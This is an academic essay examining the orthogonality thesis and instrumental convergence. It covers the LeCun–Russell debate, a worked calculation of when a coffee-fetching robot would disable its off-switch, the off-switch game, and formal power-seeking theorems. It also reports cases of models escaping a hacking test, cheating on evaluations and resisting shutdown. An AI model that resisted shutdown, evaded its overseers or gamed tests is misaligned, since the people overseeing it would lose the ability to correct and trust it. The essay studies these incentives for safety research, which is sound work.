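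Armstrong once asked how good a chess computer would have to be at chess before it started feeding the hungry, as Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, recall. The joke works partly because a chess computer knows nothing about hunger. A machine that could threaten humanity would have to know about a great deal besides chess, and the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think this undermines the case for AI risk. They accuse its defenders of equivocating on "intelligence". Their version of the argument is roughly this:

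1. Superintelligent AI may well arrive, and people would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. So superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity.

In line 1, they say, "intelligence" means general intelligence, the kind people have, but much more of it. In line 2, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. They think line 2 is false if it is about general intelligence, because people can reflect on their goals and change them. They doubt line 1 if it is about instrumental intelligence, because programs that beat everyone at chess and Go don't threaten anybody. Such a program can't step outside the game, but an adult playing against a small child can, for example by deciding to lose so that the child has fun.

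Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They think a machine would need the general's kind of intelligence to endanger humanity. They illustrate the difficulty this raises with AlphaGo+++, an imagined, vastly improved Go program. People who fear such a machine expect it to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, and that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They don't expect it to realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this division arbitrary and argue that a machine that can work out so much about the world should also be able to see that its goal is worth questioning.

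### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that both premises can be about instrumental intelligence. A machine with the goal of winning at Go would benefit from thinking about power stations and bank accounts, because these affect whether it wins. Its thinking would cover much more than the board but would still be instrumental.

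An AI can even reconsider its final goal for instrumental reasons. Häggström imagines that a stronger AI captures a paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor finds. If it obeys, its captor will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. The maximiser works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it gives up its goal. Häggström expects it to keep the goal unless it is offered an unusual bargain like this one, for the reason given in the finality argument.

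Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider whether a claim is true from being able to conclude that it is. A superintelligent machine could consider any claim that people can. But greater intelligence would make it less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. He thinks moral claims may also be false for AlphaGo+++, a machine that cares only about Go. To such a machine, he says, "better" means "leading to more wins", so it is false that, other things being equal, keeping a promise is better.

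That goes too far, because what a sentence means doesn't depend on what the listener cares about. Dung answers more simply that the machine might understand that breaking promises is wrong, and even write excellent papers on ethics, without being moved by any of it. The orthogonality thesis concerns an agent's goals, not its knowledge. Häggström gives the same answer for moral claims with a fixed meaning. The machine could learn and accept that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments, and still do it.

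The charge of equivocation therefore fails, since both premises are plausible if "intelligence" means a broad enough instrumental intelligence. There is also a reason for the division that Müller and Cannon call arbitrary, since thinking about the power supply helps the machine win, while wondering whether winning matters usually doesn't. The OpenAI model that broke out of its hacking test is a real example of stepping outside the game, apparently without ever considering whether the answers were worth getting. Dung adds that an AI might overpower humanity without being superintelligent, by being better than people in a few strategically important areas, and ethics need not be one of them.

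Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly. The remaining part of their objection is a doubt about whether a narrow goal would last in a mind of very broad ability. People have such minds, and they do revise their goals. Dung suggests that people's real final goals may be drives such as hunger, which they never revise, but a hunger striker overrides that drive for a cause she may have taken up as an adult. He suggests more convincingly that the process that fixes an AI system's goals may be independent of its reasoning, even if ours is not. Whether it is independent depends on how developers build the system. Häggström concedes that his reply is partly circular, because he assumes that the machine has a stable final goal.

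### If full rationality includes morality

Häggström takes an objection from moral philosophy more seriously. Kant held that a free will and a will under moral laws are the same, and many of his followers think that a fully rational being would act morally. Some philosophers who believe in objective moral truths reach a similar conclusion. Applied to machines, their argument goes like this:

1. Some actions are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them.
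2. A superintelligent machine would find out which ones.
3. Anyone who judges an action to be wrong is motivated not to do it.
4. So a superintelligent machine would be motivated to act morally.

In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards line 1, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards line 3, known as moral internalism. Dung warns that people who accept line 1 are more likely to reject line 3, so these percentages don't show how many accept both.

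His main objection is that internalism doesn't have the consequence people want from it. He imagines a professor of moral philosophy who always knows the right answer and never feels any inclination to act on it. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but deny that he sincerely judges anything to be wrong, perhaps because he uses "wrong" to mean what other people call wrong. A machine could likewise say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. If internalism is true, the machine never made a genuine moral judgment, but it would be just as dangerous. Hooker and Kim's argument has the same weakness, because their robot could cook the cat even if doing so didn't count as a true action.

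A Kantian might reply that such a machine wouldn't be fully rational. Bostrom can agree, because his thesis is about intelligence, not rationality. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. His preference may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning.

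Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, doubts that an agent with irrational goals can so easily be a good planner. He uses Sharon Street's version of the example, in which Hortense schedules painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified on the day and try to cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to carry her to the appointment. Her preference makes her a worse planner because she has to plan against her own resistance. This is a good argument against goals that conflict with themselves from one day to the next, but a machine that wants paperclips every day has no such conflict.

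So if the Kantians are right, the orthogonality thesis fails for fully rational agents. It could still hold for agents that are not fully rational but are extremely good at getting what they want, and such agents could be just as dangerous. An essay on the blog of Oxford University Press (2015) similarly argues that even if rational agents with conscious goals and values would all come to want the same things, a "myopic machine" might be extremely efficient at manipulating its surroundings.

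Moral machines might not be safe for us either. If intelligence shaped a machine's values, people would have less control over them. Häggström adds that the true morality might require maximizing pleasure. Human brains are probably not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so a moral superintelligence might replace us with something that could feel more of it.

### Petersen's argument from paperclips to ethics

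Petersen, whose question about what counts as a paperclip Totschnig took up, thinks intelligence might lead to ethics by another route. He doesn't assume that moral truths motivate anyone. His argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can specify a complex final goal fully in advance. A programmer who wanted paperclips would have to say whether staples count, or clips only 20 nanometres long.
2. So the machine has to learn what its final goal is.
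3. It can't check what it learns against some further goal, because that would then be its real final goal. It has to look for the version of the goal that best fits its other aims and its beliefs.
4. Its aims also have to fit those of its future selves. Software can copy and rewrite itself, so there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant.
5. The same connection runs backwards to the people who designed the machine, so their purposes help to settle what its goal is.
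6. Those people's purposes are connected in turn with everyone else's, and making everyone's goals fit together is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

On this account, the paperclip machine would work out that its designers wanted clips that people could use. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. He admits that his argument wouldn't apply to a machine whose makers had specified a simple goal exactly. He also mentions Allan Gibbard's objection to Kantian arguments of this type, that a perfectly coherent Caligula could devote himself to causing as much suffering as possible.

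The second step depends on an ambiguity in "learn". Petersen says that learning a final goal amounts to reasoning about it, but training can give a model a goal by adjusting its weights, without any reasoning about what the goal should be. The coin agent learned to run to the right this way. The fifth step is doubtful too, because understanding why someone made you is different from sharing their purpose. A man whose parents had him so that he could take over the farm may understand this and still choose another career. Petersen returned to the problem in *Machines learning values* (2020) and still found it unclear how an intelligent system could learn its final values.

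### Possible goals and likely goals

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, but people often cite it as if it showed which are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* separates three claims with that name. The weakest is that a highly intelligent AI could have almost any goal. A stronger claim is that its goals have a substantial chance of being harmful. The strongest is that intelligence and goals are almost unrelated, so an AI with goals compatible with human survival is extremely unlikely. According to the post, some advocates of AI safety argue for the weakest claim and then rely on a stronger one.

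This is another equivocation, and the word "orthogonal" makes it easier because many people take it to mean "uncorrelated". In an informal poll for the post, 14 of 16 people said the thesis implies little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In another poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is possible.

Myers and Everett say that the thesis is not a claim of statistical independence. They report growing evidence that the more capable AI models now in use tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, and attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. Yet they also write that knowing how intelligent an AI is should tell us nothing about its goals, which doesn't follow from the thesis. If nearly all highly intelligent machines came from companies that had successfully trained them to be considerate, a machine's intelligence would be good evidence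 that it was considerate.

Heylighen's main argument also concerns likelihood, though he presents it as a reason the thesis doesn't apply to language models. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^2000 possible 500-word answers, far too many for any machine to score. A language model avoids this problem by generating plausible continuations directly, and it learns what is plausible from human writing, which contains people's values as well as their knowledge. Heylighen says that a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest human flesh as a raw material.

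He is probably right that learning from human writing makes humanlike values more likely than a desire to count sand. But further training can change those values while leaving the model articulate, as happened when Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code. The ability to tell what is relevant can also serve opposite goals. Both dam programs have to take account of rain and ignore the colour of the gate.

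A link between intelligence and goals could also be bad news. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a post on LessWrong, accepts that almost any combination of the two is logically possible but argues that competition would favour agents whose goals lead them to become more intelligent and keep their options open. Its author doesn't expect such agents to share human values.

The argument for AI risk needs only the weakest claim from the orthogonality thesis, that intelligence alone doesn't rule out disastrous goals. Let *C* stand for an AI being able to take control from people, and *B* for its having a goal that would lead it to do so disastrously. The probability of both is P(*C*) × P(*B* | *C*). Even if the claim is true, P(*B* | *C*) could be tiny. Anyone who thinks it is large needs evidence about how developers make AI systems, such as cases of models that learned to cheat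 on tests and kept misbehaving after safety training.

Doubts about the thesis should lower estimates of the risk, but not to zero, as Häggström accepts. Suppose someone would otherwise put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, but agrees with Petersen that there is a 30 per cent chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical. If ethical machines would be harmless, her estimate should fall to 0.7 × 10 = 7 per cent.

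## Instrumental convergence and whether it presupposes autonomy

Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different final goals give reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. For example, an AI whose only goal was to count the grains of sand on Boracay sounds harmless, but it could count more sand if it had more computers and electricity and nobody interrupted it. The same things would help an AI whose goal was to cure diseases or make paperclips.

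The computer scientist Steve Omohundro described these common means in 2008 as "basic AI drives". *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) illustrates them with a robot whose utility function rewards only winning games of chess against good players. The robot can't win if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. If it expects someone to keep trying, it has a reason to stop that person permanently. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it also has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would resist an owner who wanted it to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro compares it to a "paranoid human sociopath", since nothing in its utility function counts against murder.

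Omohundro calls this robot autonomous, but he gave it its only goal himself, so he is using the engineers' sense of the word. His word "drive" is more misleading, since he means a tendency that a system will act on unless something counteracts it. Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests an urge that we feel and can sometimes resist through willpower. He says that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, but most people do it because failing to would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

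Bostrom lists five convergent means: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, becoming more intelligent, better technology, and resources. He thinks they would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and infers that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He also mentions exceptions. An agent that can copy itself has less reason to protect any one copy. An agent with good advisers may not need to be clever, and becoming more intelligent takes time and effort. Some agents also come to need less intelligence. A sea squirt larva, for example, digests part of its brain after permanently attaching itself to a rock, when it has less use for it. An agent with powerful rivals may lose more than it gains by gathering more resources.

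### LeCun and Zador against Russell

In 2019 Yann LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* that an AI wouldn't want to take over the world. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Animals have a survival instinct, and some have a drive to dominate others, because natural selection favoured them.
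2. AI systems did not go through natural selection.
3. So AI systems have no survival instinct and no drive to dominate.
4. So AI systems won't try to take over.

LeCun and Zador add that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate even in animals. Orangutans and elephants are among the most intelligent animals, yet female orangutans don't seek dominance, and female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. Males of both species fight over mates, which suggests to LeCun and Zador that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker has similarly argued that people who fear an AI takeover are reading a human appetite for dominance into intelligence.

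The first three lines are plausible if an instinct is something that makes an animal value survival for its own sake. But the fourth doesn't follow, because an agent can also protect itself for the sake of something else. Russell made this objection in a public online discussion, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. He imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is a chance, "however small", that someone will switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that would disable that person. Russell said that the best plan for fetching the coffee would include pressing the button, although the robot has no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

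Geoffrey Hinton makes the same argument as Russell, without the example of the off button, when he claims that an agent able to form subgoals will realise it has to survive. The enactive reply that survival can't be a subgoal is about an organism's care for its own existence, which Russell's robot doesn't have.

LeCun answered that he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people clever enough to build superintelligent machines gave them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He argued that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. Its designers would have included terms in its objective that ruled out hurting people, and could add more if it misbehaved in unforeseen ways. If all that failed, the machine would still be physically vulnerable, and a second machine built only to stop it would win, given similar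 computing power. Zador doubted that attacking people was the best plan, since they might retaliate. He said an all-powerful robot could just as well put a force field round its off-switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid.

By this stage LeCun had stopped relying on evolution and was arguing that people would notice a dangerous incentive and remove it, which is a better reason for calm. He mentioned that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell said this proved his own point, because the company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. The example also supports LeCun to some extent, since Facebook did change the objective. But Facebook's system had no plan that depended on keeping the old objective, so the example doesn't show that people could correct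 a system that had such a plan.

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, thought the disagreement came down to how reliably people could give machines the right values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9 per cent chance of success but Russell would not.

LeCun said that instrumental subgoals are much weaker than built-in objectives, and argued that otherwise orangutans would try to dominate each other. But a solitary animal that lives mostly on fruit has little to gain from ruling others, so its behaviour is no evidence that subgoals are weak. A means can matter as much as the end if there is no other way to reach that end. For example, if someone can't get to her daughter's wedding without her passport, finding it can matter as much to her as being at the wedding.

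His other point, that the robot has no reason to protect itself after delivering the coffee, is right if the robot then regards the job as finished. Bostrom considers an agent with the apparently modest goal of making 32 paperclips. After making them, it could check that there were 32 and that each met the specification, and then check again. Each check would make success slightly more certain, so an agent that maximised expected utility would keep checking, and gathering resources for more checks, unless it had something better to do. A small goal therefore limits an agent's ambitions only if the agent also settles for less than certainty, or if further checks have some downside for it.

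### When the coffee robot disables the switch

Russell called his point "a simple mathematical observation", but the result depends on the numbers. Suppose the coffee is *n* steps away and fetching it is worth 1. The robot prefers to get its reward sooner, so each step of delay multiplies the reward by a discount factor γ, a little below 1. There is a chance *p* that someone switches the robot off on the way. Disabling the switch takes one step and removes that chance. The expected rewards are:

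- going straight for the coffee: γ^*n* × (1 − *p*)
- disabling the switch first: γ^(*n*+1)

Dividing both by γ^*n* leaves 1 − *p* and γ, so the robot disables the switch only if *p* is greater than 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, the threshold is 1 per cent. If the coffee is ten steps away and *p* = 0.05, going straight to the coffee is worth about 0.859 and disabling the switch first is worth 0.895, so the robot disables it. If *p* = 0.005, going straight is worth 0.900 and the robot leaves the switch alone. Russell's "however small" is therefore true only if disabling the switch has no downside for the robot.

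The distance makes no difference here because *p* is the risk for the whole trip, but it would matter if every step carried the same risk. With a 0.001 chance of interruption per step, going straight is worth γ^*n* × 0.999^*n*, and the robot leaves the switch alone on trips of up to ten steps but disables it on longer ones. A longer task gives an agent more reason to prevent interruptions, even if people rarely interrupt.

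LeCun's safeguard also works in this example. When *p* = 0.05 and the coffee is ten steps away, disabling the switch gains the robot only about 0.036, so a penalty of 0.04 is enough to stop it. But the penalty applies only to methods the designer thought of. If the robot could instead lock the person out of the room, also in one step, it would do that. A penalty for preventing shutdown by any method would be better, but someone would have to define what counts as preventing it.

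*Fetch The Coffee!*, a forum post about the debate, defends LeCun by distinguishing two robots that Russell's story treats as one. The first is built only to carry coffee, and the button means nothing to it. The second understands "fetch the coffee" as an English sentence, so it has to work out whose coffee is meant, how much to bring, and whether a photograph of a cup would do. The post argues that it would be odd for a machine that could answer these questions correctly to conclude that killing someone on the way was fine. General intelligence might therefore bring some safeguards with it. A commenter replied that the machine might understand all this and still aim at something slightly different, such as satisfying as many requests as possible. It could then fetch coffee perfectly while breeding creatures in the basement to make endless easy requests.

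The defence is plausible for misunderstandings, and modern language models correctly infer most of what people leave unsaid. It is less plausible for motivation. OpenAI's o3 cheated on METR's tests even though it could tell METR that users wouldn't want it to.

### People who fetch coffee

Melanie Mitchell rejects Hinton's argument because people don't behave this way. She told Quanta Magazine that someone asked to get a cup of coffee doesn't try to accumulate all the resources in the world or make sure that nobody can stop them. Mitchell recommends an article by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who says it is large corporations that pursue one goal regardless of the consequences.

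People sent for coffee do take some precautions, such as checking that they have their wallets and looking before they cross the road. They don't go further because almost nobody is trying to stop them, further precautions would take longer than fetching the coffee, and they care about much else besides coffee. In terms of the worked example, *p* is below the threshold and the penalty for harming people is enormous. Mitchell's example therefore refutes the view that every goal leads to unlimited power-seeking, but it is compatible with the claim that most goals give some reason to stay in operation.

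She also says that nobody worries about OpenAI's video generator Sora protecting itself from shutdown, and that we worry about chatbots only because they talk. But another difference is that Sora produces a video on request, whereas a coding agent may carry out hundreds of actions and can choose each one with later ones in mind. A shutdown halfway through would interrupt the agent's work, and the agent can take that into account.

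### A robot with a reason to keep its off-switch

Russell's own remedy is to build machines that are unsure what people want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues analysed the idea in a model called the off-switch game. A robot is considering an action and wants whatever its owner wants, but it doesn't know whether the action would be good for her. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.6 that the action is worth +10 to her and 0.4 that it is worth −10. It has three options:

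- It acts at once, which is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.
- It switches itself off, which is worth 0.
- It tells her what it plans to do and lets her decide. If she knows what is good for her, she allows the action when it is worth +10 and switches the robot off when it is worth −10, so this option is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot does best by leaving the switch in her hands. The extra 4 over acting at once is the value of her knowledge.

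The result changes if she makes mistakes. If she decides wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring to her is worth 6 − 10*e*. At *e* = 0.4 that is 2, the same as acting at once, and above 0.4 the robot does better to ignore her. The result also changes if the robot becomes certain that the action is good. It then expects 10 from acting and can't get more by asking, so any chance that she will make a mistake is a reason to bypass the switch. The remedy therefore works only if the robot aims at what its owner wants and stays suitably unsure about it, because a robot whose only goal is to make coffee gains nothing by learning whether she wants any.

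The coffee robot's reason to disable its switch and this robot's reason to keep its own both follow from an objective and some probabilities, not from a will to live or a willingness to obey. Changing a single number can reverse the decision.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Each of these examples concerns one goal, whereas instrumental convergence is a claim about many. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed the first formal theory of how common such incentives are. Suppose an agent can end up in any of *k* states and stay there, and one of them is shutdown. If we take any goal that ranks one state highest and shuffle its values among the states in every possible way, the highest value lands on shutdown in 1/*k* of the shuffles. In the other (*k* − 1)/*k*, the agent has a reason to avoid shutdown. That is three-quarters of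 the shuffled goals with four states, and 99 per cent with a hundred.

Turner and colleagues had proved that in a small environment with four such states, at least half of the shuffles favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli raised this lower bound to three-quarters in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which matches the simple case. They suggest that in the video game Pac-Man, where a living player can reach thousands of other situations, perhaps only one goal in a million would favour dying immediately.

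The theory defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state *s* and a discount factor γ, the formula is

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[*V**(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V** is the most reward an agent can collect starting from *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and E is the average over possible goals. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves only the reward the agent can still influence, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, because the agent must stay in one state and the average reward there is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

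The theorems hold under strict conditions. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent always knows which one it is in, and it follows the best possible policy for its reward. The main result about shutdown concerns agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. Delays don't affect that average, so the extra step that held back the coffee robot wouldn't matter to such an agent. A strict majority of shuffles favours avoiding shutdown only if the agent has at least two other states in which it could stay for ever. For agents that value earlier reward more, the proof requires the options that follow one choice to include a relabelled copy of all the options that follow the other, a symmetry that real environments rarely have.

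Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good rewards and that trained systems are rarely optimal, but expect their main conclusions to carry over. They only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at other agents' expense.

### Thorstad on the step from useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that he thinks people conflate. The first is that power, money and the like would help with many goals. The second is that many intelligent agents would pursue them. The third is that many agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad would find money very useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An argument that AI threatens human extinction requires the third claim,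 and most defences of instrumental convergence support only the first.

He objects to using the theorems to fill the gap, partly because they mainly concern avoiding shutdown. If an AI were already trying to disempower humanity, its resistance to shutdown would explain why people couldn't stop it, but not why it was trying. Also, "power" in the theorems means only the ability to achieve one's goals, which an agent may want for a purpose such as saving whales.

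His second objection is a thought experiment that replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large collection of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep and from which it can never return. If there are 97 states in Dreamland and three others, the same counting of shuffles implies that 97 per cent of goals favour going to Dreamland. If that prediction is sound, people can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If it isn't, because a sensible agent would see that all 97 states are much the same, then counting states is not a good way to predict whether an agent would avoid shutdown.

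The thought experiment shows that the fraction depends on how finely someone divides up the world. It is a weaker objection to the coffee example, which doesn't depend on counting states. The robot there has one known goal, and both shutdown and Dreamland would prevent it from fetching the coffee.

Thorstad's third objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If his options are helping, robbing, blackmailing and murdering her, most ways of shuffling his values would favour a crime. But he isn't law-abiding by luck, because his upbringing didn't pick his values at random. Training doesn't pick an AI system's goals at random either, and the orthogonality thesis doesn't imply that it does.

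Defenders can reply that training sometimes goes wrong. Thorstad accepts this but says that the known examples are mild or involve very simple systems. He thinks language models understand too much to pursue a badly worded goal to a monstrous conclusion. To test an example of Russell's, he asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It said no, because its goal would be to save lives. The answer is good evidence that the model understands the request, but weak evidence about what a more capable agent would do under pressure, because models have behaved well in conversation but badly when carrying out tasks. Thorstad is more convincing when he says that mild misbehaviour doesn't show that catastrophic misbehaviour is likely.

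### Gallow and Tarsney on agents with random goals

Other philosophers accept for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are random, and ask what would follow. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, first distinguishes having something from pursuing it. Being a billionaire would help him with his goals, but he doesn't try to become one, because he would rather spend the time on other things and would probably fail. If an agent wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources or improve its mind would keep you waiting.

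Gallow then proves that in any single decision between two acts with different expected consequences, an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either one. If it has to choose once between calculating more digits of π and taking people apart for their atoms, its intelligence gives us no reason to expect the second. But he finds that such an agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve its desires, and acts that give it more choices later. The third bias resembles the result of Turner and colleagues, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a bias towards survival or power in the ordinary sense, since killing everyone, for example, would also remove many options that involve other people.

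The second bias partly agrees with the finality argument, which holds that a rational agent won't change its final goal. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes even that claim, arguing that abandoning a goal isn't in itself a failure to take the necessary means to any goal the agent has.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends the instrumental convergence thesis. He treats an agent as having more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. If one option offers everything another does and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first offers more in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. A destroyed agent can bring about only the probabilities that result from its doing nothing. An agent that survives can usually bring about those same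 probabilities by doing nothing, and it can do other things as well. Survival is therefore a convergent means in his framework, provided that the agent gives up nothing to survive.

Most real choices add some options and remove others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices in a way that predicts what a random agent will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can have one of two powers. It can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other three equally likely, or it can raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, which leaves the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster will choose the first power, because it gets a good outcome for certain instead of with probability 5/6. An agent that wants only one particular outcome will choose the second, because its chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3. We therefore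 can't say which power is greater without knowing something about the agent's goals.

Tarsney thinks this matters less for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost at will. Nearly every expected-utility maximiser would want such power, unless it already expected to do very well or the attempt would sacrifice too much. The thesis may predict very little in a world of many competing powers, where no agent can hope for near-absolute power. He also points out that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would defer to any suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

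Nate Sharadin, whom Tarsney cites as a more general sceptic, argues that the instrumental convergence thesis depends on an account of what it means for an action to promote a goal, and that the usual accounts don't support alarming conclusions. *The Veto Variable* (September 2026) tries to defend the thesis without assuming anything about which goals are likely. It derives a reason to resist human override from premises about the agent's persistence. But it concedes to Gallow that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size "yields an incentive, not a prediction".

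That concession seems right, and the coffee robot illustrates it. The robot had some reason to disable the switch at both levels of risk, but acted on it only at the higher one. Instrumental convergence alone is therefore not enough to infer a catastrophe, because the outcome also depends on how strong the incentive is, what the agent would lose by acting on it and what else the agent values. People who infer safety from the lack of a survival instinct overlook the incentive, which exists without one.

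### What an agent needs

An agent can have an instrumental reason to stay in operation only if it plans ahead, comparing what would happen if it carried on with what would happen if it stopped. Its goals also have to be stable enough that it expects its future self to keep pursuing them, and Tarsney assumes that his agents are certain of this. Finally, it needs a model of its own situation that includes the possibility of shutdown and something it could do about it.

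| | Plans ahead? | Stable goal? | Represents its own shutdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium | No | Yes | No |
| Chess program | Yes, within a game | Yes | No, only the board |
| AI coding agent | Yes | For the length of a task, more or less | Often |
| Conscientious adult | Yes | Mostly, though she can revise her goals | Yes |

None of these conditions is a form of autonomy. Suppose the coffee robot lacks operational independence and has to ask its owner to approve every step. Its calculation doesn't change, so it will propose a plan that begins with moving the off-switch out of reach. The owner can refuse, which is a good reason to supervise the robot. But the robot has a reason to disable the switch even without operational independence, which would give it the opportunity.

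Instrumental convergence doesn't require Kantian autonomy either. A robot told to fetch coffee has to stay switched on to do it. "To fetch the coffee, stay switched on" is a hypothetical imperative, the kind of principle that governs a heteronomous will, and the robot's owner chose the goal. A conscientious adult has instrumental reasons too, but Kantian autonomy gives her a way to reject a convenient means, which the robot lacks. She could do more for her favourite charity if she embezzled money for it, but she refuses because she couldn't will that everyone do the same.

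The robot lacks biological autonomy because it doesn't make or repair any of its parts. A bacterium does, but it has no instrumental reasons, because it can't represent a future in which it no longer exists. It swims away from danger because its ancestors' survival depended on doing so. LeCun and Zador are right that AI systems have no such history, but an agent that can plan doesn't need one to have a reason to avoid danger.

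Current AI agents meet these conditions to different degrees. Coding agents clearly plan ahead, or they couldn't finish tasks that would take a person days. Many can also represent their own shutdown, as experiments by Schlatter and colleagues showed. In such tests, though, researchers usually put news of the shutdown where the model will find it, so the results don't show how often agents consider being shut down unprompted.

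Stable goals are the most doubtful condition. A coding agent takes most of its objective from the latest request, and three leading models stopped resisting shutdown when researchers gave them clearer instructions. An agent with one fixed utility function would not behave this way. If Amodei is right that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations, their goals may conflict, as people's do, and the theorems about ideal agents describe them only loosely. Even so, an agent can have an instrumental reason to keep running while its task lasts. On a task that lasts for days, even a small chance of interruption at each step adds up, so the agent has more to gain from preventing interruptions.
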